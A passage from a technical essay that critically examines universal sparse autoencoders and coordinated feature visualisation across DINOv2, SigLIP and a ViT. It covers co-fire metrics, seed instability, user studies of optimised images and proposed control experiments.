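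Thasarathan and colleagues report positive scores for every pair of models, so each model's code carries some information about the others' activations. The scores are highest when a model's activations are reconstructed from its own code, at 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. Separate autoencoders reach about 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two, so sharing one list of latents lowers the score slightly for DINOv2 and by about 0.1 for the others. On close-ups of textures and on celebrity portraits, neither of which the USAE saw in training, the scores range from 0.45 to 0.75. Even on ImageNet, the USAE fails to reconstruct about 40% of the variance in the activations of SigLIP and the ViT. A feature in that remainder may have no USAE latent that we could visualise.

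R² measures the whole code at once, so it gives little information about any single latent. If a latent that accounts for a thousandth of the variance in DINOv2 decoded to something unrelated, R² would fall by only about 0.002.

This score also doesn't test DINOv2's encoder, which coordinated activation maximisation uses to define the target for DINOv2's image. Reconstructing DINOv2 from SigLIP's code uses only SigLIP's encoder and DINOv2's decoder. As in the earlier example of a lawn with a small bird on it, two models' codes can contain different latents and still reconstruct both models adequately.

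### Are the latents active at the same patches?

We can first compare the encoders using firing entropy, the measure from the previous section. It is 1 when a latent is active equally often in all three models, and about 0.63 when it is active equally often in two and never in the third.

Entropy compares only the totals, so it can't show whether the models respond to the same things. A co-fire is stricter, since it requires the latent to be active in all the models at the same patch. Here are three invented latents and the patches (numbered 1 to 6) at which each is active:

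| Latent | DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT | Entropy | Co-fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | none | 0.63 | 0 |

Latent B has the highest possible entropy, although it never fires in two models on the same input. It could stand for grass in one model, cars in another and faces in the third. Latent C fires on exactly the same inputs in DINOv2 and SigLIP, but it has no co-fires because a co-fire requires all three models.

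In the USAE, more than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents have an entropy close to 1. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret a second peak near 0.6 as latents that favour two of the models. That's probably right for most of them. An equal split between two models gives 0.63 and a 60–40 split gives 0.61, so such latents would cluster just below 0.63. But a latent near the second peak could also belong mainly to one model, since shares of 77%, 11.5% and 11.5% give 0.64.

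The co-fire proportion is the share of a latent's activations in one model that are co-fires:

co-fire proportion in model *i* = co-fires / patches where the latent is active in model *i*

For each model, we can calculate the proportion of a latent's active patches at which it is also active in the other two models. If a latent is active at 100 patches in DINOv2, 60 in SigLIP and 50 in the ViT, and 30 of those patches are common to all three, the proportions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. For the USAE, the averages are 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the ViT. For a core of perhaps 100 or 200 latents (the paper's text and caption give different numbers), the proportion is well above 0.5 and reaches 0.8.

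These figures are far above chance. If a latent were active at 1% of patches in each model independently, only one in 10,000 of its activations in DINOv2 would be a co-fire. So the matching works to a considerable extent. Still, when a latent is active in one model, it is inactive in at least one of the others about two-thirds of the time on average.

Thasarathan and colleagues read DINOv2's lower average as a sign that SigLIP and the ViT share more features with each other. The measure can't show this, because a co-fire requires the latent to be active in all three models. Each latent therefore has the same number of co-fires in every model, and a lower proportion in DINOv2 only means that the latent is active at more patches there. Latent C, which DINOv2 and SigLIP share, would add nothing to either model's proportion. Counting co-fires for each pair of models would show which pairs share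 more features.

The paper gives distributions and averages, but not the co-fire proportions of "curves", "brown grass" or the other features whose optimised images it shows. Those proportions would be more useful for interpreting the coordinated images. If "brown grass" co-fires 80% of the time, its images probably show the same feature, even where they differ. If it co-fires only 10% of the time, a bad match is the first explanation to suspect for a difference. Even a high proportion, like the result of any test on photographs, covers only what the collection contains.

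### Are the shared latents also the important ones?

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important latents are also highly universal. They measure a latent's importance by its energy, the squared length of its dictionary row after the row is multiplied by the latent's average value. The correlation between energy and the number of co-fires is 0.63 across all latents and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-fires.

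Some of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are calculated. Suppose two latents are equally strong when active and have the same co-fire proportion, but one is active ten times as often. It will have ten times as many co-fires. Its average value will also be ten times as high, which makes its energy 100 times as high. Frequent latents therefore score well on both measures even if they are no more likely than rare ones to mean the same thing in each model. Comparing energy with the co-fire proportion instead of the count would be a fairer test.

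A much larger comparison, with a different measure of importance, found no such link. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models without a shared dictionary:

1. They ran every model on 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated, for each model, how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs.
2. They approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. A dimension gives every photograph a number of zero or more, for instance high numbers for animals and low ones for furniture.
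3. They paired each model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. This was possible without translating between activation spaces, because every dimension is a list of numbers for the same photographs.
4. They scored each dimension's universality by its average agreement with its partners, corrected for chance.

The universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recur less reliably in other models than in a second analysis of the same model. Mahner and colleagues measured a dimension's importance by how much worse the approximation became without it. The correlation between importance and universality was 0.01 over all dimensions and typically 0.08 within a single model. Dimensions peculiar to a model therefore seem to matter as much to how it organises photographs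 as those it shares with other models.

The two results may both be right, since a few dozen dimensions for whole photographs are much coarser than thousands of latents for patches. A feature such as "curves" might not have its own dimension. But the larger study is a good reason not to assume that shared latents cover most of what matters in a model.

Mahner and colleagues also asked people to label about 1,000 of the dimensions from their top photographs. People found 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, compared with only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal, 80% had top photographs that shared an object or a meaning, sometimes along with a similar appearance. If the same holds for USAE latents, shared latents will tend to produce more readable images than the rest. Readable coordinated images might partly reflect this, which would make them weaker evidence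 than they seem of how well the method would work on an arbitrary latent.

### SPARC's test with labelled photographs

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compare the content of the photographs, which co-fire counts don't measure. They use labels from a collection called Open Images. For each latent, they take the 50 test images that activate it most in one model and count their labels, then do the same for another model. They add up the smaller of the two counts for each label and divide by the sum of the larger counts. If one model's images show 40 cats and 10 sofas, and the other's show 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is 30 / (40 + 10 + 20), or about 0.43.

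SPARC averages 0.80 on this test and the USAE only 0.22. The gap looks decisive, but variants of SPARC show where most of it comes from:

| Training loss | Models choose the active latents jointly | Each model chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Includes reconstructing the other models | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Only each model's own reconstruction | 0.73 | 0.17 |

With the joint rule, the overlap is 0.73 even when the loss does not reward one model's code for describing another model. The rule makes each latent eligible for the same images in every model, so all the models draw their top 50 from nearly the same pool. If a latent were active for only the same 60 images in both models, the two lists of 50 would share at least 40 images, however the models ranked them.

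Most pools are bigger than that. With 64 of 8,192 latents active at a time, the average latent is active for up to about 880 of the roughly 113,000 test images, so the rule doesn't determine which 50 rank highest. But if those images are mostly of cats, both lists will be mostly cats too. Some of SPARC's agreement may also be real alignment that the models' encoders learned under the rule. The test can't separate this from agreement caused by the rule itself, because the models still select latents jointly during the test.

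The USAE's score of 0.22 also needs careful interpretation. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues adapted the official USAE code to their own data and ran it themselves. One of their three encoders was CLIP's text encoder, which receives captions. The USAE was not designed to find latents that fit both captions and images, and 39% of its latents were never active for text.

More worryingly, the USAE's R² for DINO's own activations was just 0.11 in this experiment, against 0.77 for DINOv2 in the original paper. This experiment used a larger DINOv2 model and one vector per image instead of one per patch, but a USAE with an R² of 0.11 has barely learned to describe DINO. The low score might reflect a mistake in the adaptation, but the version of SPARC in which each model chooses alone did even worse, at 0.07 with the full loss, so the difficulty may lie in this combination of encoders.

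Inactive latents probably lower the average too. Only 45% of the USAE's latents were ever active in all three encoders, compared with 84% of SPARC's. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues don't say how they score a latent that is never active in one of the two encoders they compare, but the spread of SPARC's scores is roughly what we would expect if such a latent scores zero. If so, leaving out those comparisons would raise the average to about 0.38 for the USAE and 0.95 for SPARC. SPARC would still be well ahead, but the USAE's active latents would look better matched than its reported average suggests.

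### A third team retrains both methods

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a USAE and SPARC on four language models with about a billion parameters each. They were promoting their own method, so this isn't a neutral comparison either. But after training SPARC, they ran the test that the Open Images experiment lacks, selecting each model's latents separately.

When SPARC selected the active latents jointly for all models, their values correlated more strongly across models than those of any other method tested. When it selected them separately for each model, the strongest correlations came from SharedSAE, a similar method that uses one random model's selection for all models in half of its training steps. SPARC's share of variance explained also fell, from 0.73 to 0.61 on average and from 0.63 to 0.25 for one of the models, Gemma-3. At least in these language models,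 a good part of SPARC's agreement across models depended on joint selection.

The USAE explained 0.76 of the variance from a model's own code and 0.64 from another model's, so its failure on DINO in the Open Images experiment isn't typical of the method. It did less well on individual latents. Ognev and colleagues listed the 50 words or word fragments that most activated each latent in each model, and looked for any that appeared in all four lists. In the USAE, they found overlap only for the frequently used latents. This resembles the vision models, where a core of latents co-fires most of the time and the rest co-fire much less. It also suggests choosing targets for coordinated activation maximisation from that core.

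Their work also gives evidence on whether matched latents affect the models' outputs in the same way. They generated written descriptions of SharedSAE's latents and scored how well each description fitted the latent in every model. The scores for what activates a latent had correlations of around 0.9 across models, but the scores for its effect on the output had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.46. Although increasing the same latent did push all the models towards the same concept, a good match in what activates a latent seems to be poor evidence by itself that the models use it in the same way.

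### Would another training run find the same latents?

The USAE's latents may depend on the particular autoencoder as well as on the models. To see how far they reflect what each model contains, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model separately. They paired each autoencoder's dictionary rows one-to-one with the USAE's rows for the same model and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the USAE's latents, 38% have a match for the ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. Random vectors with similar statistics gave no matches.

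They conclude that training on several models together discovers concepts that may not emerge from training on one. That would be attractive, but the comparison also needs a baseline of two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds. If those also have few latents in common, we can learn little about universal training from the low overlap.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) report such a figure for DINOv2 in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained TopK autoencoders four times on the same data, changing only the seed. With the rows optimally paired between runs, the average cosine was about 0.5. They say that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts remain and the rest are new. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no counterpart in another run, where the closest row had a cosine of 0.58. A pair with that cosine would have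 counted as a match in the USAE comparison.

For DINOv2, the average cosine between the USAE's rows and those of the separate autoencoder seems to be 0.36 (the paper calls this figure an area under a curve). This is far below a perfect score of 1, but a change of seed alone lowers the score to 0.5, so the added effect of universal training seems small, although the two studies used different settings. A second ordinary run might therefore also have found most of the USAE's apparently new concepts in DINOv2.

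The latents that co-fire most match those of the separate autoencoders more closely. For the top 1,000, the average cosine similarity is 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that universal training favours features that all the models represent well, since these reduce the total error most.

This instability also occurs in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a large autoencoder were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders, the type the USAE is based on, depended more on the seed than an older type did. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than as the definitive list of what the model uses.

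The unstable features may still correspond to something in the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature has little effect. Together, the unstable features reflect structure that recurs across runs, but each run divides it up differently. For example, one run might describe a plane in the activation space with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The plane is the same, but no row in one run exactly matches a row in the other. Activation maximisation would have different targets in the two runs and might produce different images, even though the model had not changed.

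Within one training run, the loss pushes all the encoders to divide features into latents in the same way, so DINOv2's and SigLIP's versions of a latent can correspond well even if a second run would have produced a different division. But because the division can depend on the seed, "brown grass" may not be a natural unit in either model. If another USAE separated grass from birds, the puzzling difference between the models' images might disappear, or turn up in another latent. Nobody is known to have trained a second USAE on the three vision models. Ognev and colleagues trained their own method from three seeds and found almost the same reconstruction quality each time, but two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well with different latents.

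### When a shared latent forces a compromise

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, question the practice of forcing features into a shared latent during training. They studied models such as CLIP and SigLIP2, which place images and texts in a common space. They trained one autoencoder on the image vectors and another on the text vectors, then looked for pairs of latents that tended to be active together on matching images and captions. Even the most strongly correlated pairs usually had different directions. For example, the activations of a pair for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between the pair's directions was only 0.58. Some of that difference may come from the autoencoders, since two trained on the same vectors also differ.

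If one latent has to represent both directions with a single dictionary row, the best choice is a row pointing halfway between them. For two directions of length 1 with cosine ρ, this loses a share (1 − ρ)/2 of each feature's squared length, or 21% at ρ = 0.58. A USAE avoids this loss because each model has its own dictionary. Its encoders still have to activate each latent on the same inputs, which may partly explain the lower R² for SigLIP and the ViT.

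Lee and colleagues instead propose training the autoencoders separately, then pairing their latents by correlation. With the same total number of parameters, this method found the right caption for a photograph 16% of the time, compared with 6% for a single shared autoencoder, and it reconstructed the vectors slightly better.

The same approach could supply targets for coordinated activation maximisation, though nobody is known to have tried it. Each model's features would be found without any pressure to resemble the other's, so joint training could not explain a likeness between the images. Each pair would have to be checked, because a one-to-one assignment pairs every latent, including those with no real counterpart in the other model.

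## Do optimised images show what a feature does on photographs?

Even if a latent means the same thing in DINOv2 and SigLIP, an optimised image shows only one input that activates it strongly, and that input looks unlike any real photograph. We usually want to know how the latent behaves on ordinary photographs, such as whether the "brown grass" latent also responds to birds. Several teams have tested whether optimised images help answer such questions, but they studied one network at a time and mostly single units. We know of no such study on coordinated images.

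### Guessing which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested people's predictions about Inception V1. This older convolutional classifier, also called GoogLeNet, has been used in much of the work on optimised images. Each unit they tested was a whole channel, which they measured by averaging a filter's response over all positions in the image.

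In each trial, participants saw reference images for a unit, some that excite it strongly and some that excite it as little as possible. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and chose the one they thought would excite it more. The reference images were either natural exemplars or images optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with natural exemplars. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. So the optimised images contain useful information about the unit, but the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, were more useful. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

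A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72% for optimised images and 91% for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, it was about 65% and 73%. The single-image condition is closest to the published coordinated comparison, which seems to use one image per model for each feature.

People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units that *Feature Visualization* had picked out as easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones. This is mildly reassuring about how representative published examples are, though ten participants could be too few to detect a modest difference.

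Natural exemplars had an advantage in this task because the two pictures to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend the design by arguing that people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. They also warn that the task can't show how useful the images are for comparing networks. Somebody who can't predict a unit's response might still notice that one model's image contains larger curves than another's. But that observation would be of little use unless the models also responded differently to curves in photographs.

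### Guessing what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Supporters of optimised images argue that the images isolate what causes a response. If so, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how removing part of a photograph changes the response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Inception V1 with 323 crowd workers and two of its authors.

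For each unit, the researchers took a photograph that excites it strongly and made two copies, each with part of the image covered by a grey or coloured square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Each crowd worker did the task under one of five reference conditions: optimised images, natural exemplars, a mixture of both, photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, or no reference images.

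Accuracy was 68% with optimised images and 60% with no references. The other three kinds of reference gave 66% to 67%, not significantly different from the 68% for optimised images. The mixture was no better than either kind alone. The two authors, who had designed the task, beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the workers' low scores.

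Even 68% is only about five percentage points more than somebody could score without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would score about 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests a simple way to measure the usefulness of an explanation:

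usefulness = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

By this measure, optimised images added about 32 percentage points in the first task, compared with about 42 for natural exemplars. In the second task, which was about causes, optimised images added about 8 points and natural exemplars about 6 or 7, so optimised images were no longer worse but weren't clearly better.

### Newer networks and harder photographs

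These two studies used a single network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task with nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt and vision transformers. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

With natural exemplars, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although the newest are far larger and some were trained on 400 million images. Photographs also helped more than optimised images in all seven networks tested with both. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples came closest to being an exception. Its optimised images helped significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but still less than photographs.

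The researchers made no optimised images for the two vision transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted method and found a step in one published procedure hard to justify. This gap matters here because DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT are all vision transformers.

For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by replacing the photographs that excite a unit most and least with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, that would be roughly the tenth strongest instead of the first. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images and also dropped sharply with natural exemplars, so neither gave people a good understanding of the unit's ordinary behaviour.

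We can't apply these percentiles directly to USAE latents, which are inactive at most patches. If a latent is active at 1% of patches, the 99th percentile is the point at which it switches on, so the harder task would test whether people can tell when the latent is active. That would be useful to know about "brown grass", but this experiment didn't measure it.

All three studies used optimisation methods that predate MACO. In later user studies, people predicted more accurately with MACO images than with images from the older methods, and Görgün and colleagues reported a further gain for VITAL. Neither result shows whether an optimised image of a USAE latent would help more than the photographs that activate it.

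*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) studied models closer to those in the published comparison. It tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, including DINOv2, SigLIP and two trained on labels. Participants predicted where a feature would be active in a new image, or described what the feature represented. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

Features from DINOv2, SigLIP and the other two general-purpose models were consistently harder to understand than those from label-trained ViTs of the same size. The study compared models, not kinds of explanatory image, so it doesn't show whether optimisation helps. But it is a reason for caution when the ViT's image for a shared latent is the easiest to read, because people may find that model's features easier to understand in general.

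### Does the network process an optimised image like a photograph?

The results of experiments with people depend on the participants as well as the images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a check that needs no participants. If the optimised image for "cat" represents what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

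They tested this on Inception V1, using the output units because each has a known class:

1. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten optimised images for each, with the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. They ran the network on these images and on photographs, leaving out photographs that it misclassified.
3. In each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. This is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order from weakest to strongest.
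4. They averaged the correlations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and an optimised image with a photograph of its class.
5. They rescaled the last average so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes.

The score is (*v* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*), where *s* is the average for the same class, *d* for different classes and *v* for optimised images. If *s* is 0.5, *d* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.32, the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1.

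The score was close to 0 in about the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimised image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as much as a photograph of a pizza would. The score rose in the last third, which was nearly inevitable because the search had optimised the final response.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the low scores arise because the network treats any unfamiliar kind of image differently. They recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other collections, including one that contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in those collections still resembled each other more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the low scores.

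They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. I think this is somewhat too strong. Low scores in the earliest layers don't matter much, as they acknowledge, because an image can have unusual edges and colours and still show the right object. Low scores in the middle layers, which respond to things like parts of objects, are more worrying.

But the correlation also seems to treat each position in a layer separately, so an optimised image with the right parts could get a lower score because they are in the wrong places. Photographs vary in layout too, but their subjects tend to be near the centre, while optimised images often repeat a pattern everywhere. Averaging each channel over all positions before calculating the correlation would show how much layout affects the score.

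A good score wouldn't prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that has only seen cows on grass. If a unit responds to the grass and its optimised image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image would score well but mislead us about what the unit responds to.

As far as we know, no one has applied the check to MACO images of sparse autoencoder latents. In tests by Fel and colleagues, MACO images were closer to photographs in the intermediate layers than older optimised images were, so they might do better on the check. To apply it to a latent such as "brown grass", we could replace the class photographs with the photographs that activate the latent most in one model, and use photographs that activate unrelated latents as the lower baseline.

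### The same peak can belong to different functions

A second problem is that even a perfect search would show only which image produces a feature's highest response, and this doesn't determine how the feature responds to other images.

Suppose two features respond only to how much of a picture is covered by grass:

| Share of the picture covered by grass | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
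| Response of feature P | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Response of feature Q | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

As the share of grass in an image rises from 0 to 1, P stays low until the halfway point and then climbs steeply, while Q climbs steeply first and then levels off. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so a perfect search gives the same images for both, an empty picture for the minimum and a field of grass for the maximum. But a photograph that is half grass barely activates P and almost fully activates Q.

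Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider an observer who knows which inputs excite a unit most and least, knows the unit's response to each, and uses some rule to predict its response to every other input. For any such rule, there is a function with those extremes for which at least one prediction is wrong by at least half the distance between the minimum and maximum responses. The observer could guarantee an error no larger than that without looking at the images, by always guessing the midpoint.

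This holds for neural networks in general, even if the observer knows that the function never falls as its inputs increase, as is true of P and Q. For convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, the guaranteed error shrinks only to a quarter of the range. A perfect prediction is always possible for a constant function or for a straight line with a single input, but an image has thousands of inputs. Knowing a strict enough limit on how quickly the response changes with the input can also help.

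People in the experiments could predict better than chance even though the theorem rules out a guarantee of this, because the theorem is about the worst case. A real unit may happen to behave as its optimised image leads people to expect. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know how often ordinary training produces misleading units, and that finding out would require a much better theory of training than exists now.

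They did find some evidence that simpler units are easier for people to predict. For 84 units of Inception V1, they started the search from a photograph and measured how sharply it changed direction in its first steps. People tended to predict units with straighter paths better, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of the turn and people's accuracy. Another measure, which compared the whole path with a straight line, showed no relationship with accuracy, so the evidence is only preliminary.

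The theorem also applies loosely to natural exemplars, because two functions can agree on the five or ten photographs that activate them most and differ on the rest. The practical advantage of photographs is that we can easily look at more of them, including those that activate the feature weakly or not at all.

TopK gives USAE latents an additional threshold that an optimised image doesn't show. If the best image for a latent is a field of grass, we still don't know how much grass a patch needs before the latent becomes active.

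### What this means for two features

Geirhos and colleagues consider one function at a time, but I infer that their argument extends to pairs. Two features could have similar optimised images but respond differently to photographs, or have different optimised images but respond similarly to photographs.

If P is DINOv2's version of a latent and Q is SigLIP's, the two optimised images could be identical fields of grass, as they were for features A and C in the first section, even though the photograph that is half grass would give 0.1 in one model and 0.9 in the other.

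Features can also have different best images but agree on photographs, as A and B did on any collection without seabirds. Two features could even agree on every photograph. Let *g* be the share of a picture covered by grass and *n* the share covered by some fine texture that never occurs in photographs. Suppose one feature responds with *g* and the other with *g* + 2*n*. On photographs, *n* is always 0, so the two responses are equal. But a search can fill the picture with texture, which gives the second feature a response of 2, while grass gives at most 1. The first feature's optimised image is therefore all grass, and the second's is all texture.

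A regulariser that excludes the texture would make these two images match, which would be an improvement here if we only cared about photographs. But it could also hide a real difference in how the models respond to unusual inputs (see the section on noise). Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can alter a model to change its optimised images completely while keeping its accuracy almost the same.

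### Features with several triggers

Many features have more than one trigger, although the discussion so far has assumed one kind of best image for each. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Triggers that look quite different may also be related. For example, a latent for keypads might respond to telephones, door locks and calculators. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) is about the different types of feature that a single neuron can learn.

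Suppose a unit's response can reach 10 for a cat face and 8 for a car. The image that maximises the response then shows a cat face. A search that starts near a car-like pattern may end with a car instead, but a single image is likely to show only one of the two. Averaging the response over the image's patches doesn't solve this, because replacing a car with a cat face in any patch raises the average. In practice, a search might stop at a mixture of the two, which could be even harder to interpret.

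Rewarding several images for differing from each other, as in *Feature Visualization*, can bring out the car, but the result depends on the weight of the reward. In the next table, the unit also responds weakly to grass (a value of 2), and I made up the values for the difference between the two images in each pair. A pair's score is its total response plus the weight times the difference.

| Pair of images | Total response | Difference | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 2.5 | Score, weight 4 |
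|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and cat | 20 | 0 | **20** | 20 | 20 |
| Cat and car | 18 | 1 | 19 | **20.5** | 22 |
| Cat and grass | 12 | 3 | 15 | 19.5 | **24** |

The search finds the car, the unit's second trigger, only when the weight is between 2 and 3. At a weight of 1 the car doesn't appear, and at 4 the search produces grass, which hardly activates the unit. The right range will differ between units and between models, so the 2023 study adjusted the weight separately for each so that the images would activate their units to a similar degree.

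In a coordinated comparison, one image per model could easily mislead. The latents might seem to differ because DINOv2's image shows a telephone and SigLIP's a calculator, even though both latents respond to both objects. A real difference could also be missed if both images show telephones but only one latent also responds to calculators.

Natural exemplars can miss triggers for a similar reason. If a collection contains hundreds of cats that excite the unit more than any car does, the top nine photographs will all show cats. We would find the cars only by looking further down the list or by grouping the photographs before choosing examples.

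### The case for optimised images

The best reason to use optimised images rather than just photographs is that things occur together in photographs, so a collection may not show which of them the feature responds to. For example, Zimmermann and colleagues mention that a dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face. If a unit responds only to the eyes, the photographs that activate it most will still be full of dogs' faces, and we might conclude that it detects faces.

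A search can change the eyes and the face separately. Adding an eye raises the response and adding a muzzle doesn't, so the optimised image should contain eyes without muzzles. DeepDream's dumbbells are the reverse case. They had arms attached, which showed that the network had included something most people would have left out. In principle, an optimised image can also contain a combination that is missing from the collection.

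The search doesn't always separate things this cleanly, partly because MACO can't leave a background empty. But if the two things never occur apart in natural images, the search can still provide information that natural exemplars may lack, however many there are.

The study with covered photographs tested this argument and found no clear advantage for optimised images. But its squares were 90 pixels wide, and one that covered a dog's eye would often have covered much of the face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limited how precisely they could cover the part that mattered. Optimised images should help most when the cause is small or closely tied to something else, and this test may have been too coarse to detect a benefit in those cases. A more precise test would remove only the eyes from some photographs and only the rest of the face from others.

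People may also fail to use information that the images contain. Participants in the first study disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimised images were, and some found them exhausting to interpret. Researchers therefore have reason not to rely on a viewer's impression of an optimised image, but they can still use the image to generate hypotheses.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend optimised images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advise always combining them with other methods, including natural exemplars. For example, the larger patterns in DINOv2's images for "curves" would be a reason to show each model the same curve at several sizes and record how the latent's value changes.

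## When does a likeness or difference between the images count as evidence?

Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which a match or mismatch between optimised images is misleading. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they made the optimised images for all 512 units nearly identical by adding a second computation to each unit. This computation outputs zero for photographs but dominates at the higher activations that optimisation reaches, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet didn't change. In Inception V1, they replaced the optimised images for all the units in the last layer with unrelated ones, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

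Nobody is likely to have tampered with DINOv2, SigLIP or the ViT in this way, but ordinary causes can lead to the same mistakes:

| Observation | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The images look alike | The latents respond to the same thing | Swap test, then photographs |
| The images look alike | The regulariser gives every image similar properties | A second regulariser, and images for unmatched latents |
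| The images look alike | The viewer expects a likeness | Viewers who don't know the feature or the model |
| The images differ | The latents respond to different things | Swap test, then edited photographs |
| The images differ | The latent is a bad match | Co-fire proportion for that latent |
| The images differ | The searches started from different noise | Many seeds per model |
| The images differ | The models have different input sizes or patch grids | Equal sizes and grids, or one model at two sizes |
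| The images differ | One search worked less well | Each image's response in its own model, compared with photographs |

Thasarathan and colleagues report only two of these controls, the common patch grid and co-firing. Nobody is known to have applied the others to coordinated images, so the designs below are proposals unless they come from a named study.

### Seeds and input sizes

With one image per model, we can't tell a difference between two models from a difference between two searches on the same model. The remedy is to repeat each search from several seeds and measure something in every image. Suppose we make five images for "curves" in each of two models and measure the widest curve in each image, in pixels (the numbers are invented):

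| Model | Width of the widest curve | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 40, 52, 60, 68, 80 | 60 |
| SigLIP | 36, 44, 50, 56, 64 | 50 |

DINOv2's curves are 10 pixels wider on average, but the widths within each model vary by at least 28 pixels. If we had made only one image per model, 7 of the 25 possible pairs would have shown the wider curve in SigLIP. Even if the models didn't differ, one of them would have the wider curve in at least 18 of the 25 pairs about 31% of the time, so the 10-pixel difference would be weak evidence that they do.

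More seeds would make the estimate for "curves" more precise, but would give no information about other latents. Testing a general claim, such as that DINOv2 favours larger patterns, requires many latents, chosen before anyone sees their images. Twenty latents with five seeds each would test it better than one latent with a hundred seeds.

Chance also affects the training of the models. In one experiment in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained each of four convolutional architectures from two random seeds. With such copies, one can compare the difference between two architectures with the difference between two networks of the same architecture. Retraining DINOv2 would take a lot of compute, but training a second ViT on ImageNet would take less.

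The best way to control for input size is to use versions of the models with the same patch size and number of patches. Where that isn't possible, we can run one model's searches at two input sizes. If DINOv2's curves were 60 pixels wide at one size and 50 at another, input size alone could account for a 10-pixel difference between DINOv2 and SigLIP.

### Baselines for likeness

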